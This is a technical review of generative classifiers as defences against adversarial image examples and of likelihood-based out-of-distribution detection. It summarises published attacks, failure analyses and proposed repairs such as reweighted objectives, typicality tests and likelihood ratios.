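The code produces the image and, separately, the label. The score for each label is an estimate of log p(x, y), so it has a definite meaning that the raw scores of a discriminative network lack. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used it in three rules for rejecting inputs:

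- The marginal rule rejects an image if log p(x) is too low, meaning that it looks unlike any of the training data.
- The logit rule rejects an image if log p(x, y) is too low for the label y that the classifier chose. A picture of a cat that has fooled the classifier into answering "dog" should be an improbable picture of a dog.
- The divergence rule compares the label probabilities with their average for training images of the chosen class, and rejects the image if the two differ too much.

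The best argument for this kind of defence is based on the logit rule. If the generative model were perfect, an image that passed this rule would have to look like a real member of the predicted class. An attacker could then succeed only with an image that really was ambiguous, and the divergence rule should catch many of those.

On MNIST, the best version of deep Bayes kept only 30% accuracy under a white-box attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and the other generative versions kept between 2% and 7%. When distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs, the best version kept 84% with a limit of 0.05. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, two of the fully generative versions scored below 50% even without an attack. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma therefore trained deep Bayes on features from VGG16, a discriminative image network. This version reached about 90% accuracy on clean images and was much more robust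 than VGG16 alone.

They also checked for hidden gradients. Attacks that did not use the model's gradient did worse than attacks that did, as expected when the gradient is useful. They then designed an attack on the classifier and detector together, which could evade detection only if it fooled the classifier less often. They still cautioned that their models might not withstand every attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined the most robust version. They noticed that even unreasonably large perturbations had not brought its accuracy to zero. On MNIST the largest perturbation limit was 0.5, enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. They also found that, because of its random codes, the model misclassified an ordinary test image 5–10% of the time when they submitted it repeatedly.

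The score has four parts: the reconstruction error, the error in the label decoded from the code, and two terms for the probability of the code. Only the label error differed much between classes. An attack on the label error alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets, with perturbations limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

In the formula above, p(x|z) does not contain y, so the label can affect the reconstruction only through the encoder's choice of code. In practice, a small network that predicts the label from the code seems to have largely determined the classification, which is a discriminative step. Part of the model's score did account for the whole image, but that part had little effect on the label.

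The detector also failed when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested its best-performing rule, a version of the divergence rule. It caught only 20% of the MNIST attacks and 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks, even though these attacks weren't designed to evade it. When the researchers took the detector into account, they fooled the complete CIFAR-10 system every time. The generative model in that system received only VGG16's features, so the attack only had to give an image the features of an image from another class. The other two rules should be just as easy to evade the same way, because they use the same features. On MNIST, each adversarial image worked 90% of the time, and the attack succeeded on every image once the researchers removed the randomness from the codes.

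### Why adaptive tests still missed the weaknesses

Tests like these were rare at first. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that almost no defences faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Carlini and Wagner had urged designers to attack their own defences before claiming robustness. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially, but did not refute the claims for adversarial training.

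In their 2020 study, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, including deep Bayes, although most had come with adaptive tests. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adjusting it to their own. Complicated defences were harder to test well, because an attack that tries to handle every component at once can fail where an attack on the most important component would succeed. The researchers sent their findings to all thirteen teams. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The researchers concluded that a claim of robustness needs a stronger test, not that the techniques were worthless.

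### Reconstructing from the winning capsule

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) introduced a defence in *DARCCC* and attacked it in the same paper. The defence uses a capsule network, in which groups of neurons called capsules each output several numbers describing a feature. The final layer has one capsule per class. After the network classifies an image, a second network tries to rebuild the image from the predicted class's capsule alone. The system flags the image as adversarial if the reconstruction differs too much from it. Frosst and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of normal images.

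A discriminative network classifies the input and reconstruction only checks the result, so the method needs much less computation than ABS. It also depends less than MagNet does on the premise that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold. A digit 4 that the network has labelled 9 may look normal, but it should still be hard to rebuild from a description of a 9.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the method more widely in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. On MNIST, a standard attack changed the capsule network's label 99% of the time, but the detector caught every successful attack. Altering the contrast made the network misclassify 92% of the digits, and the detector flagged essentially all of these errors. The contrast change was not designed to evade the detector, so later attacks do not undermine that result.

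Qin and colleagues then ran an attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a good reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of images on which it succeeded undetected. For comparison, they attached the same kind of reconstruction network to two ordinary networks. One reconstructed the input from the neurons assigned to the winning class, and the other from the entire last hidden layer.

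| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 37.9% | 75.5% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary network, winning class only | 87.7% | 86.0% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary network, whole layer | 70.5% | 90.0% | 99.9% |

When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, the capsule network's undetected rate was 34% on MNIST and 79% on SVHN. The capsule network did best throughout, but restricting the reconstruction to the winning class did not consistently help the ordinary networks, so much of the advantage may come from the capsule architecture. These figures come from the designers' own attack, and a stronger one might succeed more often. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did not include a capsule detector among the thirteen defences they attacked in 2020.

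Both capsule papers argue that many of the undetected images should not count as failures. When the attack tried to turn house numbers into zeros, several of the results did look like zeros, so a system that accepted them was arguably right. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network also succeeded much more often between classes that look alike, which was not true of the ordinary networks. The argument for the logit rule predicts this outcome. However, this evidence is weaker than the detection figures, because the researchers judged the resemblance from examples instead of measuring how often people saw the new class, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did for altered MNIST digits. Without that measurement, it is hard to say how much of the 97.5% on SVHN should not count as failure.

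Like ABS, the method relies on pixel distance and has to account for the background. The reconstruction has to match the entire picture, but the winning capsule describes only one class. Qin and colleagues expected pixel distance and the background to cause trouble in more complex photographs, and they called the approach "misguided" for ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs.

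## Flow models on natural images: why likelihood barely notices the label

ABS and the capsule detectors both compared images by pixel distance, which is a poor guide to meaning in photographs, and normalizing flows avoid this. A flow computes an exact likelihood in one pass, with no encoder to mislead and no slow search, so flows seemed a natural way to extend generative classification beyond handwritten digits. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019). Their flows mostly behaved as hoped on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they classified badly until the researchers changed the training objective, and even then one attack fooled both the classifier and its detector on every image. Fetaya and colleagues traced most of the trouble to maximum likelihood, the usual objective for training such models.

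### One network and ten bell curves

A flow turns an image x into a code z = f(x) that has as many numbers as the image and loses none of its information. ABS had a separate model for each digit, but here all ten classes share one network. Each class y has only its own bell curve in the space of codes, with centre μ_y and spread σ_y. The log-likelihood of an image under a class is

log p(x|y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, σ_y²) + log |det J(x)|

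J is the matrix of derivatives of the code with respect to the pixels, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. This second term is the same for every label, so it drops out when the classifier compares labels, and the prediction depends only on which class's bell curve fits the code best. A flow could therefore model photographs in general very well but hardly be able to classify them, because its ten bell curves almost completely overlap.

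### What the label is worth

Maximum likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x, y) over the training images. This quantity splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first part measures how well the model predicts the image, whatever its label, and the second measures how well it predicts the label from the image. A model that learns nothing about the label can give each of the C labels a probability of 1/C, which makes the second part log C. A model that always identifies the label with certainty reduces it to zero. Ignoring the label therefore adds at most log C to the total.

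For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the label carries at most log C = 3.3 bits of information. Each image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values, or 3,072 dimensions, and the flow needed 3.47 bits per dimension, or about 10,700 bits per image. The label therefore accounts for at most 0.03% of the total, or 0.001 bits per dimension, which is too little to show up in a figure rounded to two decimal places. The total is approximate because Fetaya and colleagues added channels of random noise to the images to give the network more capacity. This should not affect the likelihood, but the model may not capture the noise perfectly.

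A confident mistake can also add more to a model's loss than an even guess would. If a model gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, it loses 20 bits on that image, six times as much as with an even guess. A model that can't yet tell the classes apart reliably does better by this measure if it spreads its probability across them.

*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) reports that giving an autoregressive model the label of each ImageNet picture, one of a thousand, barely changed its log-likelihood but made the pictures it generated look much better. The label was worth only about 0.003 bits per colour value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) makes a more general point with a mixture of two models. If a good model supplies 1% of the mixture and a bad one the other 99%, the mixture's log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats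 (6.6 bits), below the good model's. That difference is easy to miss on images with thousands of dimensions, even though almost every image the mixture generates comes from the bad model.

When trained with plain maximum likelihood, the flow model of Fetaya and colleagues classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 96.9% on MNIST. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, also did poorly on CIFAR-10. It reached a better likelihood than the flow but an accuracy of only 25.5%, where random guessing would get 10%.

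The researchers tried two main repairs. One gives the label more weight in training, by minimising

−log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of dimensions. Dividing the first term by 3,072 makes the label count about 3,000 times as much as it does in plain likelihood. This raised the flow's accuracy to 83.2%, and a similar change raised PixelCNN++ to 85.8%. The other repair, which they call a split prior, sets aside a small part of the code for the label and trains that part much like the output of a discriminative network. It did slightly better, at 84.0%. Bell curves with heavier tails and a form of label smoothing, which softens the penalty for confident mistakes, made little or no difference.

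Both successful repairs made the likelihood worse. The split prior raised the flow's negative log-likelihood from 3.47 to 3.53 bits per dimension, or by roughly 180 bits per image, while the label carries only 3.3 bits. Choosing by likelihood alone would therefore favor the flow without the split prior, which has 56.8% accuracy.

By Bayes' rule, a model that matched the training distribution exactly would classify as well as any discriminative model, so maximum likelihood is not the wrong objective. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, and nearly all the improvement in likelihood comes from modeling image content unrelated to the label. Much of that content is detail that people can hardly see. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) reports that almost invisible changes to an image drastically shift the average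 log-likelihood of standard models.

### A wrong label does not make an image improbable

The label's small effect on likelihood also weakens the logit rule in the deep Bayes detector, which works only if the model assigns a cat image a very low likelihood under the label "dog".

To give the correct label a probability of at least 1 − δ, a classifier with C classes needs its score to exceed every other score by no more than

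log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

For ten classes and a confidence of 99.999%, this gap is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. The log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs differ by far more than that. A cat picture can therefore be a hundred thousand times less probable as a dog than as a cat, enough to classify it as a cat, while its likelihood as a dog is still normal for the test set. When Fetaya and colleagues paired each test image with its most probable wrong label, they could not use likelihood to identify the mislabelled pairs as outliers.

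They then attacked the repaired models. Their detector rejected any image that needed more than a set number of bits per dimension. The threshold accepted every real MNIST test image but rejected 21.4% of the real CIFAR-10 test images. Attacks could change an MNIST image by an L2 distance of up to 1.5 and a CIFAR-10 image by up to 33/255, which is enough to shift every colour value by about 0.6 of a brightness level. The table shows how often an attack fooled the split-prior model and escaped detection.

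| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on the classifier alone | 1% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack on the classifier alone | 36% | 72% |
| Gradient attack on classifier and detector | 14% | 3% |
| Boundary Attack on classifier and detector | 0% | 100% |

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. To target the detector too, the researchers treated "not a real image" as an eleventh label. They started from a real photograph of another class because the detector would have rejected the usual random image. The attack then had to keep the image acceptable to the detector throughout. With the reweighted model, the results were the same, 0% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

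If Fetaya and colleagues had used only the gradient attack, the CIFAR-10 system would have looked very robust. They point out that the deep Bayes evaluation, which had reported similar robustness on two classes of CIFAR-10, did not include the Boundary Attack.

To find out why the attack worked on one dataset and not the other, they blended pairs of real images from different classes:

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀, with α running from 0 to 1

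An image halfway between a 3 and a 7 is a grey tangle of both digits, and a good model of digits should assign it a low probability. The MNIST flow did, and the detector accepted the blends as real at every step for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs of images. On CIFAR-10, it accepted them at every step for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more probable under the flow than the real photographs at either end. The class probabilities also changed smoothly from one label to the other, whereas on MNIST they dropped sharply. An attacker could therefore blend a ship into a frog without the detector rejecting any image along the way.

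Blending two photographs lowers the contrast and smooths out detail, which probably makes the result easier to predict pixel by pixel. Similarly, likelihood models sometimes assign higher likelihoods to whole datasets of unfamiliar images than to their training data.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10's classes are harder to tell apart than MNIST's, its images are in colour, and the label "cat" doesn't determine where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the cause was the last of these differences, the variation that remains once the label is known. MNIST has little of it, so once you know the digit, you can predict most pixels fairly well from the average training image of that digit.

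BG-MNIST, a dataset made to test this, replaces the black background of each digit with a random greyscale image from CIFAR-10. The pixels that identify the digit stay the same, so classification is about as easy as before, but modelling the image is harder. Other versions use blurred backgrounds to add the extra variation gradually.

With the reweighted objective, the flow classified 98% of the digits correctly on unblurred backgrounds, compared with 99% on plain MNIST. But it needed 4.58 bits per dimension, compared with 1.10 on plain MNIST and 3.53 on CIFAR-10. With the heaviest blur, it needed only 1.67. On the unblurred version, as on CIFAR-10, blends halfway between two images did not become improbable, even though they contained two half-faded digits and the model could tell digits apart almost perfectly.

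This control separates the difficulty of the classes from the amount of irrelevant variation, and indicates that the variation accounts for most of the failure. It also fits the earlier doubts about ABS, whose success depended on images that contain little besides the digit. It does not show that likelihood alone would have identified the digits, since the 98% came from a model with a strongly weighted label term. It also does not test shortcuts, because the backgrounds were random and carried no information about the label, unlike the water and land in Waterbirds. A background that predicted the label would be at least as hard to model and would also be useful for classification.

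### A nearly perfect model with undetectable errors

Fetaya and colleagues proved that a close fit to the data does not guarantee that a generative model will avoid these problems, though better models might still solve them.

An adversarial example that escapes detection must lie where the model gives both a high density and a confidently wrong label. If the model fits the data well, such places can take up only a tiny volume. Many inputs could still be near one, because in many dimensions the region within a short distance of a small set can be enormously larger than the set itself.

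Their counterexample consists of nested spheres. Take points in 1,000 dimensions and two equally common classes, A and B, with numbers chosen here for illustration:

- Points of class A lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, except for one in 10,000, which lies inside the ball of radius 1.
- Points of class B lie in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3, except for one in a million, which also lies inside the ball of radius 1.

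Suppose the model describes class B perfectly but simplifies class A by spreading its points evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball's volume grows as the 1,000th power of its radius, so this ball is 1.1^1000, or about 10^41, times as large as the inner one. An even spread therefore puts practically all of class A in the thin shell, which is almost exactly right. The simplification lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.006 bits.

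Inside the inner ball, however, points are a hundred times more likely to belong to A than to B. Yet the model gives the ball a probability of 10^-41 under class A and 10^-6 under class B, so it classifies points there as B with near certainty.

Almost half the data lies in the thin shell, where the model correctly predicts A. An attacker can move any of these points into the inner ball by pushing it inwards by at most 0.1. The true label is still A with 99% probability, but the model now predicts B. The likelihood doesn't reveal the attack, because the model's density is much higher inside the ball than in the shell.

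The general proof shows that, for any required closeness of fit and any perturbation size, given enough dimensions, there is a data distribution and a model that fits it that closely, yet more than a third of inputs have an undetectable adversarial example. The model's average error is tiny because it is wrong only where data are rare, but an attacker can move common inputs into those regions.

This rules out a guarantee based on the quality of the fit. Schott and colleagues could still compute a safe distance for a particular image and a particular ABS model, because they used the distances themselves. The spheres are an artificial dataset, and the proof doesn't show that flows fail on photographs for this reason. Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the model or from the geometry of the data.

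### Turning up the label with an information bottleneck

If maximum likelihood gives the label too little weight, one reply is to change the objective and keep the generative classifier. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, took this route. The information bottleneck is an objective that rewards a code for keeping information about the label and penalises it for keeping information about the input. A flow by design keeps everything, so they added a very small amount of noise to the images, which made the amount of information finite and the trade-off well defined. For small noise, the objective reduces to

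loss = −log p(x) − β log p(y|x)

These are the two parts of the log-likelihood from before, with the second multiplied by a weight, β. At β = 1 the loss is ordinary maximum likelihood. Ardizzone and colleagues explain that this loss draws each image's code towards the centre of its own class but doesn't push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. A larger β puts more weight on the label, which pushes the code away from the other centres.

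On CIFAR-10, the flow trained with plain likelihood reached 38.3% accuracy. Setting β to the number of dimensions raised accuracy to 89.7%, compared with 93.5% for a discriminative ResNet, but worsened the likelihood from 4.81 to 5.25 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the plain flow reached 2.1%, barely above chance. A bottleneck version with a lower β reached 57.4%, well below the ResNet's 70.7%.

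The second term is the quantity that a discriminative classifier maximises, except that p(y|x) here comes from the flow's class likelihoods through Bayes' rule. With β equal to the number of dimensions, the loss is almost identical to the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues, differing only by about one part in 3,000 in the weight on the label. The bottleneck gives a theoretical reason for the repair and better results from it, but it does not contradict the diagnosis, because the accuracy comes from a discriminative term that gives the label far more weight than plain likelihood does.

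The generative part still had some benefits. On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck flow was much better calibrated than both the ResNet and the plain flow, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its images also gave some insight into what it had learned. When Ardizzone and colleagues generated frogs, they got only textures, and concluded that the model recognised frogs by texture alone. Texture could easily be a shortcut, and learning to model whole images had not prevented the model from relying on it.

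Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled the method to full-size ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes. They matched their flow's design to ResNet-50 as closely as they could, though the flow needed about twice the computation, and tested several settings of β. Their β is on a different scale, so even β = 1 gives the label far more weight than plain likelihood does. Corruption error in the table combines the errors on images damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, and lower is better. The last column gives the average size of the perturbation an attack needed.

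| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Corruption error | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 98.5 | 0.016 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 92.5 | 0.014 |
| Flow, β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 86.8 | 0.009 |
| Flow, β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 83.1 | 0.008 |
| Flow, label term only | 76.3% | 47.01 | 83.4 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | none | 78.2 | 0.008 |

A flow trained without any label term needed 2.59 bits per dimension. Even the most generative classifier needed 1.75 more bits per dimension, or about 260,000 more per image across 150,528 dimensions, while the label carries only 10 bits of information.

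The flows came close to ResNet-50 in accuracy only when they modelled images poorly. They did not cope better with damaged images at any setting, and the more generative ones did worse, partly because they were less accurate on undamaged images. Mackowiak and colleagues concluded that the better generalisation others had reported for generative classifiers did not hold on ImageNet. Damaged images are a different test from spurious correlations, but the result is still evidence against a general advantage for generative classifiers.

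The most generative flow required perturbations about twice as large as ResNet-50 did, but the attacks still succeeded on all 200 test images, and many of the perturbations were hard to see. The flows with β = 1 and β = 2 were also almost 100% confident in their wrong answers, compared with 67% for ResNet-50 under the same attack. The detector built into the β = 1 flow was partly effective. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 92 against the ordinary attack and 75 against one also designed to evade it. For β = 2, the score fell from 77 to 37. The evasive attack lowered the contrast of the whole picture, which raised the picture's likelihood enough to hide the added noise. This is consistent with the high likelihood of the blended photographs.

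Mackowiak and colleagues also measured how wide an area of the image affects each feature inside the network. In the flows with low β, each feature responded mainly to a patch about 64 pixels wide, the narrowest that the network's design allowed. With higher β, the patches widened until they resembled those of a discriminative network. Local texture therefore seems to be enough for a good likelihood, while recognising an object requires information from a larger area.

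The flow makes shortcuts easier to look for because its class probability splits exactly into contributions from different regions of the image. A user can see whether a prediction rests on the object or the background. In one example, a bird's head was evidence for one species and its feathers were evidence for others. But Mackowiak and colleagues did not measure how often the flow relied on backgrounds, or whether it did so less than ResNet-50.

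### Stronger flows

Flows have improved greatly since then. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TARFlow, a flow built from transformers. It set new records for image likelihood and generated pictures comparable to those of diffusion models. If earlier flows classified poorly only because they were weak models, TARFlow should classify well.

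Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing Backwards*, tested a TARFlow model, trained on likelihood alone, on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels. To avoid computing a thousand likelihoods per image, they gave the model an equal mixture of all the labels and picked the label whose weight, if increased, would raise the likelihood fastest. The model classified 40.0% of the images correctly this way. Guessing would get 0.1%, so a strong model can learn a good deal about the label from likelihood training. Ordinary discriminative networks are still far more accurate, although a full comparison of all the likelihoods might give a different figure for TARFlow.

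More training did not reliably improve accuracy. On a version for 256×256 images, accuracy fell from 46.0% after 400,000 training steps to 40.2% after a million, while the quality of the generated pictures improved. This is consistent with the log C argument, since a model can keep gaining likelihood from image detail while it gets somewhat worse at identifying the label.

The researchers then trained the flow to match its internal features to those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Accuracy on the 64×64 images rose to 57.0%, and the generated pictures improved. This training adds no direct term for the label, but it brings in knowledge from outside the likelihood objective. In shorter runs, DINOv2 raised accuracy from 37.4% to 57.4%, while two other well-known encoders, CLIP and MAE, left it between 37% and 39%. Diffusion classifiers, whose training objectives weight the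 image's detail differently, had reached high accuracy on photographs before TARFlow appeared.

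## Using likelihood to recognise unfamiliar inputs

The label accounts for a tiny part of an image's likelihood, which is a problem for a flow that has to classify. This should matter less for recognising unfamiliar images, since a picture of a lorry differs from a picture of a bird in nearly every pixel. A generative classifier can compute p(x) anyway, so using it to flag unfamiliar inputs would take almost no extra computation. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing to classify any input whose density is too low. By 2018 deep generative models seemed good enough to do this with photographs.

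### Higher likelihood for house numbers than for the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, one of the best normalizing flows of the time. They trained it on one dataset, then computed the likelihood of test images from that dataset and from another with images of the same size. The table gives averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

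| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

The CIFAR-10 model assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which were absent from its training data, than to its own training images. The SVHN images' log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits per image higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test images. The whole range of SVHN likelihoods had shifted upwards, so a few outliers did not cause the difference. A detector that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore reject CIFAR-10 images before it rejected house numbers.

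Glow models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to images from their own training dataset. The ImageNet model gave modestly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as well. The effect ran in only one direction, since a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved like Glow on both pairs in the table. The CIFAR-10 flow showed the gap throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left the gap almost unchanged.

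### Low variance and low complexity

In the standard Glow, SVHN's higher likelihood came from the term that measures how much the network stretches the space around an image. But when Nalisnick and colleagues built a version in which this term was the same for every image, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

The simpler version allowed them to derive an approximation. If two datasets have the same average image, the difference in their expected log-likelihoods is roughly

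E_new[log p(x)] − E_train[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_new − Σ_train)]

H contains the second derivatives of log p at the average image, and each Σ describes how much the pixel values of a dataset vary. For this flow the relevant entries of H are negative, so a dataset that varies less gets a higher likelihood. SVHN's average image is close to CIFAR-10's, but its pixels vary less in all three colour channels. With the measured variances, the predicted advantage for SVHN is

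(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ²

The a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the code distribution. No term can be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network has learned. The approximation is crude because it extrapolates from a single image, but the researchers could test a prediction from it. When they moved all pixels towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance without changing the content, the likelihood of both datasets rose.

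Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) gave a related explanation in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They compared a dozen datasets under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that images of a single colour had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. They measured each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this measure and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9.

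To vary complexity alone, they took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. On this account, the likelihood of an image depends mostly on how easy it is to compress, and little on whether it resembles the training data.

### Density and typicality

A region can have high probability density and still contain almost none of the total probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suspected that this explained the earlier result, and illustrated the effect with a high-dimensional Gaussian (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019).

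Suppose each of an image's 3,072 colour values is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey, with standard deviation σ. The density is highest at the plain grey image. But the squared distance of a random sample from grey is a sum of 3,072 terms that average σ² each, so nearly every sample lies about √3072 σ, or 55σ, away, where the density is lower by a factor of about e^1536. Samples still fall there because the volume at that distance is so much larger than the volume near grey, and in practice no sample looks plain grey. Information theorists call the region that contains nearly all the samples the typical set.

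House numbers could be in the same position as the grey image, because the CIFAR-10 flow never generated anything that resembled one. The researchers therefore proposed a test that treats an unusually high likelihood as just as suspicious as a low one. It accepts a batch of M images as familiar if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

where H is now the average of −log p over the training images, and ε comes from repeatedly resampling a held-out set. The test worked on several of the difficult pairs, although results for the same pair varied drastically between generative models.

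A typicality test cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods fall within the normal range. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) collects results measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher warning score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the test scored 0.870 on SVHN but only 0.548 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs have a similar style but mostly show different things.

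### Thin regions, model error and architecture

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains the gap between density and probability through local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which an image can change while remaining plausible under the model. Simple images have few such directions, so the region around them is thin and holds little probability even when its density is high. The paper's detector flags an image if either its likelihood or its local dimension is too low. It did much better than likelihood alone, which supports the explanation. However, the paper's dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods. The detector probably works anyway because it only needs to rank images correctly.

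Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that errors in the models cause the problem. CIFAR-10 has no house-number class, so a correct model should give such images a density close to zero. The error might be very small, judging by 2018 figures from Nalisnick and colleagues. A flow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers, about 1,020 fewer bits per image than the CIFAR-10 flow. A model could therefore assign house numbers a total probability of only 2^−1020, distributed as in the SVHN flow, and still match the density the CIFAR-10 flow gave them. It would never generate a house number and would lose practically nothing on its training images, so maximum likelihood would do little to correct the error.

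This calculation also suggests that the explanations based on model error, typicality and local dimension are largely compatible. All three allow high density to coincide with negligible probability, but they disagree about whether this would also happen with a perfect model.

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes likelihood's failure to recognise unfamiliar inputs to training a single model, when many models would fit the same data but disagree on other inputs. Averaging five flows did not help on SVHN, but averaging discards the disagreement between models, which a detector could also use.

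The architecture may also contribute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, point to coupling layers, in which a flow uses half of the values to shift and rescale the other half. A layer can do this by predicting pixels from their neighbours, which works on almost any image. Changing the layers improved detection. But PixelCNN and VAEs fail in the same way and have no coupling layers, so coupling layers can be only part of the explanation.

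### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect model, because density depends on how the data are described. Suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that 0.9 is nine times as dense as 0.1. If we instead record u = x⁴, which loses no information, the density of u is 1/(2x²), and the same two points have densities of about 0.6 and 50. The point that looked anomalous now looks far more normal than the other. Anyone who uses low density as a warning is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that a particular description of the data is the right one.

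A ratio of two densities avoids this, because both change by the same factor. It is also what Bayes' rule requires:

odds that x is unfamiliar = [p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x|familiar)] × prior odds

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that we can't infer this ratio from p(x|familiar) alone. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. The correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would detect unfamiliar values better, because it ranks values by how far right they are.

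With real data too, a better generative model does not necessarily make a better detector. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted bell curves to the features of ImageNet pictures, and detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows did at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better, especially when the unfamiliar images had very different content.

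### Likelihood ratios and other repairs

Several repairs supply the missing half of the ratio. Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 that background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit, inflate the likelihood of unfamiliar images. They trained a second model on randomly perturbed images, intended to capture the background but not the object, and subtracted its log-likelihood:

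score = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

This only works if both models capture the background equally well. Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor, which needs no training. If the compressor stores x in L(x) bits, their warning score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A compressor implicitly assigns the image a probability of 2^−L(x), so S is also a log-likelihood ratio. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, S raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was smaller, from 0.582 to 0.736, and with PixelCNN++ the AUROC stayed close to chance at 0.535.

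*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares both corrections on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUROC for some of the unfamiliar datasets.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compression correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
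| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
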